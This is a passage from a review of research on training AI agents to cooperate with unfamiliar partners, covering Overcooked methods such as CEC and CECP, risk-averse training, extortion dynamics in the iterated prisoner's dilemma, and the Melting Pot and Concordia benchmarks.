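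The example is a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or declines and scores 0. He then learns the true number. Each Alice has her own code, one of the 24 possible one-to-one matches between numbers and letters. Bob will lose points if he guesses with the wrong code, so declining every time is a safe compromise that scores 0. But he can average about 12 points out of 16 by declining only when a letter is new and otherwise guessing the number it stood for before.

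When Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob agent with a small pool of Alice agents, it did about as well as their own method. As the pool grew, Bob settled on a fixed policy and did worse than their method.

Their method trains several specialists and chooses among them during play. It first groups the training partners by how well they play with one another, then trains one specialist for each group. For each group, it also trains a network to predict a partner's next job, such as fetching an onion. A general network learns to make the same prediction for partners from every group. During a game, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far.

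In Overcooked, the agent with specialists did at least as well as a single agent in six of seven kitchens when both players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the researchers varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both agents improved as the pool grew, but the one with specialists improved more. So the compromise policy limited how much the single agent gained from variety.

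The specialists got several training runs while the single agent got one, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers made the new test partners by the same method as the training partners and did not test the agent with people. Three of the researchers also worked on the quality-diversity study, so the two papers are not fully independent support for the same explanation.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) also uses existing methods to choose training partners and changes how the agent learns from those partners. The partners differ in which conventions they can follow, and the agent has to find out what each one can do.

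### Steering a team towards better play

In some kitchens, the cooks must complete a long chain of hand-overs before they earn any reward, so partners trained on the reward alone may never discover good teamwork. If they don't, making the population more varied just produces more ways of playing badly. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) therefore adds a training signal besides the reward.

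Their method, influence-based team steering, keeps the maximum entropy bonus for unusual actions. It adds a reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up with a useful step soon afterwards. This produces a pool of teams, each with a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1. A network then estimates the probability p(m) that the current play comes from team m, and the agent earns a bonus whenever

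Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has two teams with scores of 0.2 and 0.9. If the current play resembles both equally, Q is 0.55. If it soon looks 80% like the better team, Q is 0.76 and the bonus is 0.21.

Sheng and Paleja tested the method with 30 people. Ten played one-on-one with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent. Each person or pair played in three kitchens with each of three agents: the steering agent, an agent trained with a maximum entropy population, and GAMMA, which uses a generative model to simulate many more partners. The participants could not talk to one another.

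The steering agent scored significantly higher in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. With one person in Pipeline, a kitchen with a long chain of hand-overs, its teams averaged 251.4, compared with 217.0 for maximum entropy and 173.7 for GAMMA. With two people in Forced Coordination, its teams averaged 479.1, compared with 435.1 for maximum entropy and 423.0 for GAMMA. The researchers corrected for the two comparisons in each combination, but not for all twelve. If they had, only the advantage over GAMMA in Pipeline would have remained significant.

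The study gives modest evidence that varied partners work better when they are also good at teamwork. It doesn't test whether the agent needs varied partners, because the agent's training pool includes the diversity bonus. In a simulated two-player kitchen where rewards were easy to find, self-play scored 800.9 and the steering agent scored 775.7.

### Why the varied population failed

Varied partners can still help, even on the benchmark that produced the poor quality-diversity result. Wang and colleagues also tested agents in a football game with three cooperating attackers. The self-play agent achieved 0.20 of a best response's score, while five methods that train with a population achieved between 0.75 and 0.81. The uncertainty ranges of those five overlap, so having a population mattered far more than the method used to vary it. In a foraging task, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity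 to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found that varied partners helped even when the agent already trained in varied environments.

A better explanation is that the search measured the wrong kind of variety. It made the cooks behave differently, but different behaviors don't necessarily call for different responses from a partner. It also left the cooks similar in skill. This explanation is a conjecture, because Hedayatian and colleagues did not measure how much the best responses to the cooks varied.

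The agent may also have had too little time to learn from the population. Wang and colleagues gave agents 100 million training steps for populations of 36, while Hedayatian and colleagues gave theirs 50 million. The number of training steps was the same for all five populations in the comparison, but the one with the most kinds of work to learn may have needed more. The result of the partner-change test fits this explanation too, since an agent that has not yet learned to tell its partners apart would respond to them all the same way.

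To separate these last two explanations, researchers could train a specialist for each quality-diversity partner and find which specialist does best with each test partner. If the best specialists score badly, the population lacks the partners an agent needs. If they score well, the population is adequate, and the single agent failed to learn the right responses or to choose among them.

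## Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

An Overcooked agent usually trains in a single kitchen, even when it has many partners. McKee and colleagues had found that training on more levels helps agents cooperate on new levels. Jha and colleagues asked whether varied layouts could also replace varied partners. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent plays only with copies of itself, but the layout changes from game to game. Training maximises the average of S(π, π, m) over randomly generated layouts, where S(π, π, m) is the score when policy π plays with its copy in layout m.

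### A game with two destinations

The simplest test uses a small grid with two green squares. Two agents start on opposite sides. They lose 1 point each step and earn 3 if they are on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents. As in the passing game, separate self-play runs may settle on opposite conventions, and agents from different runs can then head for the same square. Fictitious Co-Play can teach an agent to go down when its partner goes up, but only for this one arrangement of squares.

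CEC agents trained on random arrangements that did not include the fixed one. In the fixed arrangement, an ideal agent needs three steps to reach a square and then gains 2 points on each of the other 97 steps, which makes 191 points out of a notional 200, or 0.955. CEC agents from separate runs averaged 0.931 when playing together in that arrangement. They averaged 0.966 in 100 new arrangements, where the squares can be closer. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents did significantly worse in both tests, although they had trained on the fixed arrangement.

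CEC did less well in a version that adds two pink squares and rewards the agents for standing on different squares of the same colour. This gives them four ways to succeed instead of two. In the fixed arrangement, CEC agents scored 0.404, less than half their earlier score, compared with 0.251 for population-trained agents and 0.083 for self-play agents.

### Training in generated kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 solvable layouts. It works as follows:

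1. Take the walls of one of the five standard layouts and remove everything else.
2. Place an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where a cook can reach them, then add a second set on the remaining walls.
3. Put the cooks in random positions, one in each half if a wall divides the kitchen.
4. Rotate half of the kitchens by 90 degrees.
5. Discard any kitchen that matches one kept for testing.

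Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, so it could encounter at most one in about 39 million of the possible layouts. The comparison agents trained for just as long, but each in a single standard layout.

One of the rival methods was E3T, which Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* to avoid having to train a population of partners. The agent trains with a copy of itself that takes some of its actions at random. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action from the partner's past actions. In Overcooked, Yan and colleagues found that E3T did at least as well as methods that train with a population, and took less training.

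Jha and colleagues tested all the agents in the five standard layouts, which the CEC agents had never seen, and in 100 newly generated ones. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero in every new layout. CEC agents could cook in the new layouts, though the walls were familiar and only the equipment had moved. In the standard layouts, CEC agents averaged 130.5 in cross-play, more than agents that had trained there. Training CEC agents for another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard layout raised their score in that layout but lowered it in the new ones.

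The zeros are weak evidence about partners. An agent that has known only one kitchen can learn a routine such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact", and this fails when the pot moves, whoever the partner is. The scores in the standard layouts are a more serious challenge to the idea that agents need varied partners. However, Kang and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained ten agents with each method. These are their cross-play scores:

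| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |

CEC beat self-play in all four kitchens, but Fictitious Co-Play did far better than CEC in two of them and about as well in the other two. The CEC agents trained for 3 billion steps and the other agents for 30 million, not counting the runs that produced the Fictitious Co-Play partners.

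### The study with 80 people

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people through Prolific to play with the agents in random order, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The CEC agents were new to both kitchens, while the main Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents had trained in them. Teams with a CEC agent scored significantly more than teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < 0.001) but less than teams with an E3T agent, although E3T had done worse than CEC in cross-play.

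People nevertheless preferred the CEC agents, rating them the most adaptable and consistent, the least frustrating and the most enjoyable to play with. The version with extra training in the test kitchen also got significantly better ratings than E3T (p < 0.01). CEC agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents get out of a person's way even when this means delivering less soup, and that they adapt to people who play badly, which also lowers the score.

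### Why a changing kitchen may discourage memorised conventions

In a ring-shaped kitchen that never changes, two copies of an agent can learn to always walk clockwise. If the pot and the onions move between games, clockwise is sometimes the longer route, and the copies score more by taking whichever route is shorter. Agents trained separately can all learn that rule because it follows from the task, so two agents that have never played together will often make the same choice.

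This resembles the shuffled labels of Other-Play, but Other-Play shuffles them differently for each player, while two CEC copies see the same kitchen. The copies can still share an arbitrary rule for choices that the layout does not settle, such as which way to go around a ring when both ways are equally long.

The agents' movements fit this account. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled when paired. A CEC agent worked with both. It moved around the kitchen more evenly and spent most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving counter, while the self-play agents used at most one pot. CEC agents also need memory. Without it, they never scored above zero in the two-destination game.

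A simpler explanation is that varied layouts give an agent practice in more situations. Gessler and colleagues had found that such practice reduced failures with strangers in the original kitchens, but in their harder version of the game, where the players have different information, even exhaustive practice did not produce good coordination. Jha and colleagues did not distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

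### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Varying the layout and the partner at the same time is hard. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to CEC, the cross-play score in the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the random actions and changing layouts together made learning so noisy that it would have needed a larger network and more training.

Patrick Zhang and colleagues later introduced a method that does combine them, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. It has two stages:

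1. Train six agents separately by self-play across generated layouts, exactly as in CEC. Save an early, a middle and a late copy of each, which makes 18 frozen partners.
2. Train a new agent with these partners, again across generated layouts.

The new agent also has a second task, which is to predict the next state of the kitchen. Its network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network chooses an action from z, and another part uses z and that action to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Training maximises

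J − λL, where L = the average of −log p(next state | z, own action).

J is the average score over partners and layouts, and λ sets the weight of the prediction task. L is small when the network gives a high probability to what happens. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot, holding an onion. To predict how many onions the pot will hold after the next step, the network has to predict whether the partner will drop the onion in. So z must contain information about the partner as well as the layout.

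Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a foraging game, in which two agents score by meeting at either of two goals and staying there. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals moved to new places. CEC agents could handle new goal locations with a familiar partner, but did worse with a new partner. When both the goal locations and the partner were new, CEC agents scored about half as much as CECP agents.

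CEC came close to a perfect score in the two-destination game, where agents need different squares. Agents that each head for the nearest square will often end up on different ones. In the foraging game, heading for the nearest goal often sends agents to different goals, so they need a further rule about who gives way. This may be why changing the layout was enough in the two-destination game but not in the foraging game.

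In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score both in the five standard layouts, which it had not trained in, and in 100 new ones. It also did best with clones of human players. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with each of six kinds of agent, in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Teams with the CECP agent scored significantly more than teams with any of the others, which included CEC, Fictitious Co-Play and agents trained with CoMeDi and maximum entropy populations. People also found the CECP agent more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. The six did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study.

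Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the cross-play score throughout training. Some of CECP's success therefore comes from prediction, so the comparison with CEC doesn't show how much comes from the varied partners alone. Comparing CECP with a CEC agent that has the same prediction task would be fairer.

CECP also takes seven times as many training steps as CEC. At 3 billion steps per agent, training the six partners and the final agent takes 21 billion. Jha and colleagues reported that CEC was still improving when they stopped at 3 billion.

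### What varied partners add

The CEC results count against the strongest claim for varied partners, that an agent must train with several to cooperate with strangers. A single self-play partner can be enough if the task changes often. The agent still had to respond to varied behavior, because its copy took different routes and did different jobs in each new kitchen.

Varied layouts did not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues looked at what their self-play partners, all trained as in CEC, did with an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. An agent that trains with all of them gets practice with both.

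The agent also practises with partners of different skill levels. After it had played with a partner for a while, Zhang and colleagues could tell from z whether that partner was an early, middle or late copy, which they could not tell from a CEC agent's memory. The CECP agent used this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the nearest pot held one onion and the upper pot held two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the last one. With an unskilled partner, it walked to the upper pot and completed that soup itself.

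CECP produced the best agent even though its partners were not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the members of each population differed in their choice of action. Averaged over the five layouts, the divergence was 0.299 for CECP's partners, 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play's and 0.429 for CoMeDi's.

An earlier study, *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025), also varied both partner and layout. It trained an agent with frozen earlier copies of itself in 6,000 generated layouts, favouring the pairs of partner and layout with the lowest scores. With a model of human play, the agent did better in five unseen layouts than one trained by self-play in random layouts. With 20 real people, it did better in every layout except the hardest. Favouring low-scoring pairs also helped, so the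 gain cannot be attributed to the partners alone.

Kang and colleagues proposed state-blocked coordination, which creates varied partners through changes in the environment. A training partner loses points for going near a particular state, such as one square of the kitchen, so it has to find another way to do the job. The kitchen stays the same, and the agent is not told which state its partner is avoiding. The algorithm gradually learns not to block essential places, such as the plate pile.

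In Counter Circuit, agents trained this way averaged 168 in cross-play. Without the blocked partners, they averaged 38, about the same as with self-play. The method also did best in a game where four agents must occupy four different goals, which they can do in 24 ways. Agents from separate runs averaged 957 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play. In a study with 40 people, the method scored highest in all five standard kitchens, though Kang and colleagues had tuned its settings for each one.

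### Caution instead of a population

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train an agent to expect that its partner may let it down, instead of varying the layout or the population. The players in their games share a reward, but each also incurs a penalty for its own effort, so a player can gain by leaving the work to the other.

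If q is the partner's actual policy, a strategically risk-averse agent values its own policy x at

min over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, q)],

where U(x, p) is the agent's expected score with a partner that plays p, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The formula describes an imaginary adversary that replaces q with the most harmful policy p it can find, but pays for moving away from q. When τ is close to 0, the adversary can hardly change anything. When τ is very large, the agent prepares for almost the worst possible partner.

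In an example from Qu and colleagues, two players each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working subtracts 0.4 from the worker's reward. If the partner works 95% of the time, an ordinary agent expects 0.95 from idling and 0.6 from working, so it idles. With τ = 10, the formula gives idling a value of only 0.30, while working is still worth 0.6, so the cautious agent works. Qu and colleagues proved that in two-player symmetric games of this kind, a large enough τ rules out any equilibrium in which one player does much more of the work than the other.

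Risk aversion can even raise both players' scores. In another example, two robots push an object that needs a total force of 1, and each loses points for its own effort. In ordinary equilibrium play, each robot pushes with an average force of 1/3, which is too little. Moderate risk aversion raises this to 0.4, the best level for the pair, and stronger risk aversion makes them push too hard.

During training, a second network plays the adversary and learns to lower the agent's score while staying close to what the real partner does. Adding this network roughly doubles the training time. Qu and colleagues tested the method in a simplified Overcooked that deducts 0.2 points for every move. In all 30 self-play runs, one agent left the work to the other, so agents from different runs did badly together when both were used to idling. With risk-averse training, both agents worked, and they scored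 about as well with strangers as with their own training partners.

Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than risk aversion here, although it trained with 30 saved partners. Those partners came from self-play runs that had mostly settled on the same division of labour, and the new agent learned to idle too. The test favours risk aversion, because the penalty for moving makes idling the main problem. Rewarding random actions, which works well in Hanabi, did not solve that problem.

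The method also improved cross-play in a game of tag, where two chasers must catch a runner, and in a simulated warehouse, where robots trained in teams of four did better than self-play robots in teams of ten. When pairs of small language models debated school mathematics problems over three rounds, risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both models got right by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair. However, Qu and colleagues trained each model only once with each method.

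Risk aversion helps less when strangers follow a different convention. In the passing game, suppose the partner keeps left 95% of the time. With τ = 10, the formula gives going left a value of 0.30 and going right a value of about 0.005. The cautious agent therefore still keeps left, and it will fail with a partner who keeps right. In a small version of Hanabi, where conventions matter a great deal, risk-averse agents' scores fell when they played with strangers, though by less than those of self-play agents.

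## Partners with interests of their own

The players in Qu and colleagues' games share a reward and disagree only about who does the work. In other mixed-motive games, a player can gain directly at its partner's expense, so an unfamiliar partner may know how to cooperate but choose not to. The agent therefore needs to infer the partner's convention, as in the passing game, and also predict how the partner will respond to cooperation.

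### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
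| Player 1 defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player's payoff is 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although each player would do better if both cooperated.

In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, so each can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other has done. One strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 1 a round, while one who always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If the game has no known end and the players care enough about later rounds, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

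Agents that learn independently rarely learn to cooperate. At the start of training they act almost at random and don't react to each other, so defecting earns one more point a round and both learn to defect. Once both nearly always defect, an agent that tries cooperating loses a point and gets nothing in return. Each agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, and so ignores how its own play affects what the partner learns.

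### Learners and random strategies in one pool

Earlier methods dealt with this by taking the partner's learning into account. Some calculate how the agent's play will change the partner's next update. Others pair agents that learn quickly with agents that learn slowly and can observe how the quick ones change. Weis and colleagues at Google asked whether training with varied partners could have the same effect without either technique.

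Their agents are small neural networks with a memory, and each game lasts 100 rounds. An agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, and nobody tells it which it is facing. A fixed strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers draw each probability at random between 0 and 1.

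Most of these strategies give an agent no reason to cooperate. Suppose, as a simplification, that a partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability b after it defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and changes the chance that the partner cooperates next round by a − b. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, so cooperating is worthwhile only if a − b is more than ½, which is true of one random partner in eight. An agent that treated all partners alike should always defect, but it would miss the gains from cooperating with that one in eight. To do better, it has to work out during the game which kind of partner it has.

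Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One was a standard method, advantage actor-critic (A2C). The other was their own, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict both players' moves and rewards. Before each move, the PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

p(a) × exp(β × Q(a)),

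where p(a) is the network's prediction of its own behaviour, Q(a) is the average simulated reward after a, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The researchers then retrain the network on the new games and repeat the process, 30 times in all.

Over ten random seeds, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners. Two variations of the experiment ended in mutual defection:

- **No fixed strategies.** The learners trained only with each other. (For PPI, the researchers also removed the fixed strategies from the games used to pretrain the network.)
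- **Partner revealed.** At the start of each game, the agent received the fixed strategy's probabilities, or a signal that its partner was another learner.

The second variation is more informative because the partners were as varied as before. An agent that knows it is facing a learner can defect against all learners without changing how it plays against anyone else. Varied partners led to cooperation only when the agent had to work out who it was facing.

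### How extortion can lead to cooperation

To see why, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify a strategy during the game and switch to the best response. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

Extortion here means making it worthwhile for the other player to cooperate while keeping the larger share. Suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. A partner who always cooperates earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 a round, and one who always defects soon earns nothing. A partner who adapts will therefore cooperate, and the extorter earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Extortion doesn't work on a partner who always defects, so learning to adapt makes an agent open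 to it.

In the last stage, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. If both followed the fixed rule above, they would eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. But these agents adapt, and each gives the other a reason to cooperate. They became more cooperative over the course of a game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next.

The mixed pool combines these stages. An agent keeps earning reward for adapting to the fixed strategies, so other learners can keep pressuring it. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later in the game. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

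The evidence for this sequence is weaker for A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

The prisoner's dilemma is also a small game. A player has two possible moves and sees everything its partner does, so five random numbers can produce a wide range of partners. No similarly simple way to generate partners exists for a kitchen task or a negotiation. The learners that cooperated had trained together, so the main result doesn't show that learners from separate runs would cooperate.

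The fixed length of the game raises another doubt. A player who knows that round 100 is the last gains by defecting in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might learn to exploit the ending. They suggest, but did not test, that large language models could come to cooperate in the same way, since these models already adapt to what they read and train on varied data.

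### Melting Pot

A maker of self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use this example to explain the purpose of their test suite. Melting Pot measures how well a group of trained agents performs with unfamiliar agents, mostly in mixed-motive games.

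Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate, which is the physical setting and its rules, with a background population, which is a set of players the agents have never met. Developers can train agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but not with the background population. The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 250, set in more than 50 substrates.

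In the substrate Clean Up, players pick fruit that stops growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns the cleaner no reward. One of the background players cleans only while others are cleaning. To make such players, the researchers train networks with special rewards for chosen events, link the resulting behaviours with short scripts, and check each player in 10 to 30 games.

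In resident scenarios, the agents under test outnumber the background players, and in visitor scenarios they are the minority. One visitor scenario uses Allelopathic Harvest, where berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. Four agents that prefer red berries join twelve background players that plant green ones, and the four do best by going along with the majority.

The score is the average reward of the agents under test, scaled so that 0 is the worst agent's result (usually a random agent's) and 1 is the best (usually that of an agent trained in the scenario itself). One odd result came from a cooking scenario, where the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

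### Training for collective reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, each in two versions. In one version, each agent maximised its own reward, and in the other it maximised the group's average reward, which is an obvious way to make agents cooperate. On average, the agents trained for the group's reward did worse in the test scenarios.

In Stag Hunt, for example, hunting a stag earns a high reward only if the partner joins in, while the alternative is safe. With two of the three algorithms, agents trained for collective reward scored about as well in training as those trained for individual reward, but in the tests they scored much closer to random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Training for individual reward probably gave agents some experience of selfish partners, though nobody had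 planned it as a source of variety.

Collective reward also makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and it rewards idle agents for the others' work. But agents trained for collective reward usually left the background players better off. In Clean Up, these were the only agents that did significantly better than random.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in the larger suite, with three training runs per substrate. Collective reward again did worse overall, but it did best in several substrates, including Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. This reversed the earlier Stag Hunt result. The researchers had also changed the algorithms, training setup and scenarios, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, and the explanation for the original result may not hold in general.

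### The 2023 contest

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report on a public competition with four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and a game about claiming territory. More than 600 people took part. Teams could develop their agents on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran 80 games in each of 51 held-out scenarios. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the best published baseline.

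The winning team wrote separate rules for each substrate, watched how they performed and corrected them, without using any learning. The rules included a way of telling the team's own agents from background players. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background players with low rewards, especially if the team had used hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory.

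The top two teams also did very well in some substrates and badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately and taken other players' welfare into account.

The contest therefore provides little evidence about varied training partners. One of the more successful teams added background players to its training because its agents had learned bad habits without competitors. But the contest compared complete entries, which differed in many other ways.

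### Partners who care about others to different degrees

Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested varied partners more directly. They trained a population whose members gave different weights to other players' rewards. Each member maximised

own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ,

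with a different angle θ. At 0°, an agent cares only about itself. At 75°, its own reward has a weight of 0.26 and the others' a weight of 0.97. At −15°, the weight on the others' reward is −0.26, so the agent gains when they lose. The researchers used −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and added 90° in a game for five players.

They then froze the population, trained an ordinary selfish agent with it, and tested that agent in Melting Pot scenarios. For comparison, they trained other agents with a population of selfish partners, who all behaved similarly.

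Three of the games were spatial versions of two-player dilemmas. The payoffs to an agent, and its best response to a partner who cooperates with probability p whatever the agent does, are as follows:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Cooperate if p > ½ |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Cooperate if p < ½ |
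| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Always defect |

In Stag Hunt and Chicken, the best response depends on the partner, and agents trained with the varied population learned to adjust. In the prisoner's dilemma, each member of the population either cooperated or defected regardless of what the agent did. Defecting was the best response to all of them, so the agent learned to defect against everyone. It then met test partners who played tit-for-tat or something similar, against whom constant defection does badly.

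The scores show how little the varied population helped. "Earlier copies" means that the agent also trained with saved copies from earlier stages, as in Fictitious Co-Play:

| Game | Varied partners | Varied, with earlier copies | Selfish partners | Selfish, with earlier copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 |
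| Mushrooms (five players) | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 |

The varied population produced the best agent only in Stag Hunt, and its lead of 0.02 is small for an experiment with three seeds. In Chicken, the agent that had learned to adjust scored lower than the one that had not. It did better with partners who always cooperated, but it defected too often with partners who cooperated about 40% of the time. In the mushroom game, where players choose between mushrooms that feed themselves and mushrooms that feed others, varying the partners' skill made much more difference than varying their preferences.

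Weis and colleagues also used varied partners in a prisoner's dilemma, and their agents learned to cooperate. One likely reason is that some of their random strategies rewarded cooperation, while none of Madhushani and colleagues' partners did. An agent can train with partners ranging from spiteful to generous and still not learn that cooperating can benefit it, if none of them rewards cooperation. Weis and colleagues' agents also played half their games against partners that were still learning.

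### Language-model agents in unfamiliar company

The organisers of the Melting Pot contest later ran a contest for language models, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest's five substrates are social situations played out in text. In one, merchants haggle over fruit, and in another, workers decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough of them take part. As in Melting Pot, agents faced unfamiliar players in both resident and visitor scenarios.

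Twenty-five teams submitted agents. They all had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the surrounding program, which handles things such as memory and prompts. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions.

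Several participants reported that their agents did much better in the public scenarios than in the 14 held-out ones, which suggests overfitting. But the teams did not train the model, so the contest could not test whether varied training partners would have helped. Gemma 2 is also far weaker than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

Other studies pair released models with one another. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which four models played the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, usually defected, and every pairing of it with a larger model ended in mutual defection. Testing each model only with copies of itself would have missed this. Copies do not always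 cooperate, however. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas.

The largest of these comparisons is in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). It pairs 16 models with one another, with themselves and with fixed strategies, across 38 games and about 54,560 trials. It measures how cooperation varies between models but does not change what they trained with.

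Language models can learn to cooperate selectively without a varied pool of training partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model with a method that takes the partner's learning into account. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the trained model cooperated with itself and with a partner who always cooperated, and defected against one who always defected. The experiment used eight seeds but paired trained agents only with others from the same seed, so it did not test whether agents from separate runs would cooperate.

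A few studies vary an agent's training partners or opponents, though mostly in simple ways. *MARSHAL* (2025) compares a language model trained by self-play with one trained against a fixed expert opponent. The model trained against the expert did worse in games it had not trained on. *PillagerBench* (2025) found that self-play also has limits. It tested a language-model agent that refines its tactics between team games in Minecraft. In a game where the opponent's strategy matters little, 15 rounds of self-play improved the agent's average result against built-in opponents from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind. In a game where the opponent's strategy matters more, the agent went from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 rounds.

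*NestRL* (2026) studies adaptive partners in a cooking task with a shared reward. A language-model agent with no special training succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt. When partners adapted and differed in which recipes they could make, its success rate fell to 33%. Reinforcement-learning agents did better once they had trained with adaptive partners, but this doesn't show what the same training would do for a language model.

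*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* reports a negotiation tournament from November 2026 in which a reinforcement-learning agent trained on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rivals were competing for the same customers. An agent of the same design trained among rivals avoided this problem, but it still performed badly because some of its inputs had different values in the tournament than in training. The tournament also included nine language-model agents, but the comparison of training conditions did not involve them.

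*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) comes closest to proposing the missing experiment. Its model trained against a single fixed opponent, so it may have learned to exploit that opponent's habits rather than to bargain well. To test this, the paper suggests training against a population of models or against earlier versions of the same model.

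## How many opponents are enough in a zero-sum game

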